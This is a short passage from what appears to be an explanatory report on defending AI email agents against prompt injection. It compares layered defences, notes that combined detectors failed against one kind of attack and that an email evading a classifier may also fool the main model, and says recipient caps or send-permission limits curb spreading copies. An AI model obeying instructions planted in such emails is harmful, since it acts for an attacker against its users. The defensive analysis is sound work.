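The experiments support layering defences that fail for different reasons. Gemini's training and the added warning worked much better together than training alone, while the detectors that Nasr and colleagues combined all failed against the same kind of attack. An email that gets past a classifier may well get past the main model too, since both process the same words. Capping recipients or withholding permission to send works regardless of the wording, so either would still limit the copies after the other layers had failed.
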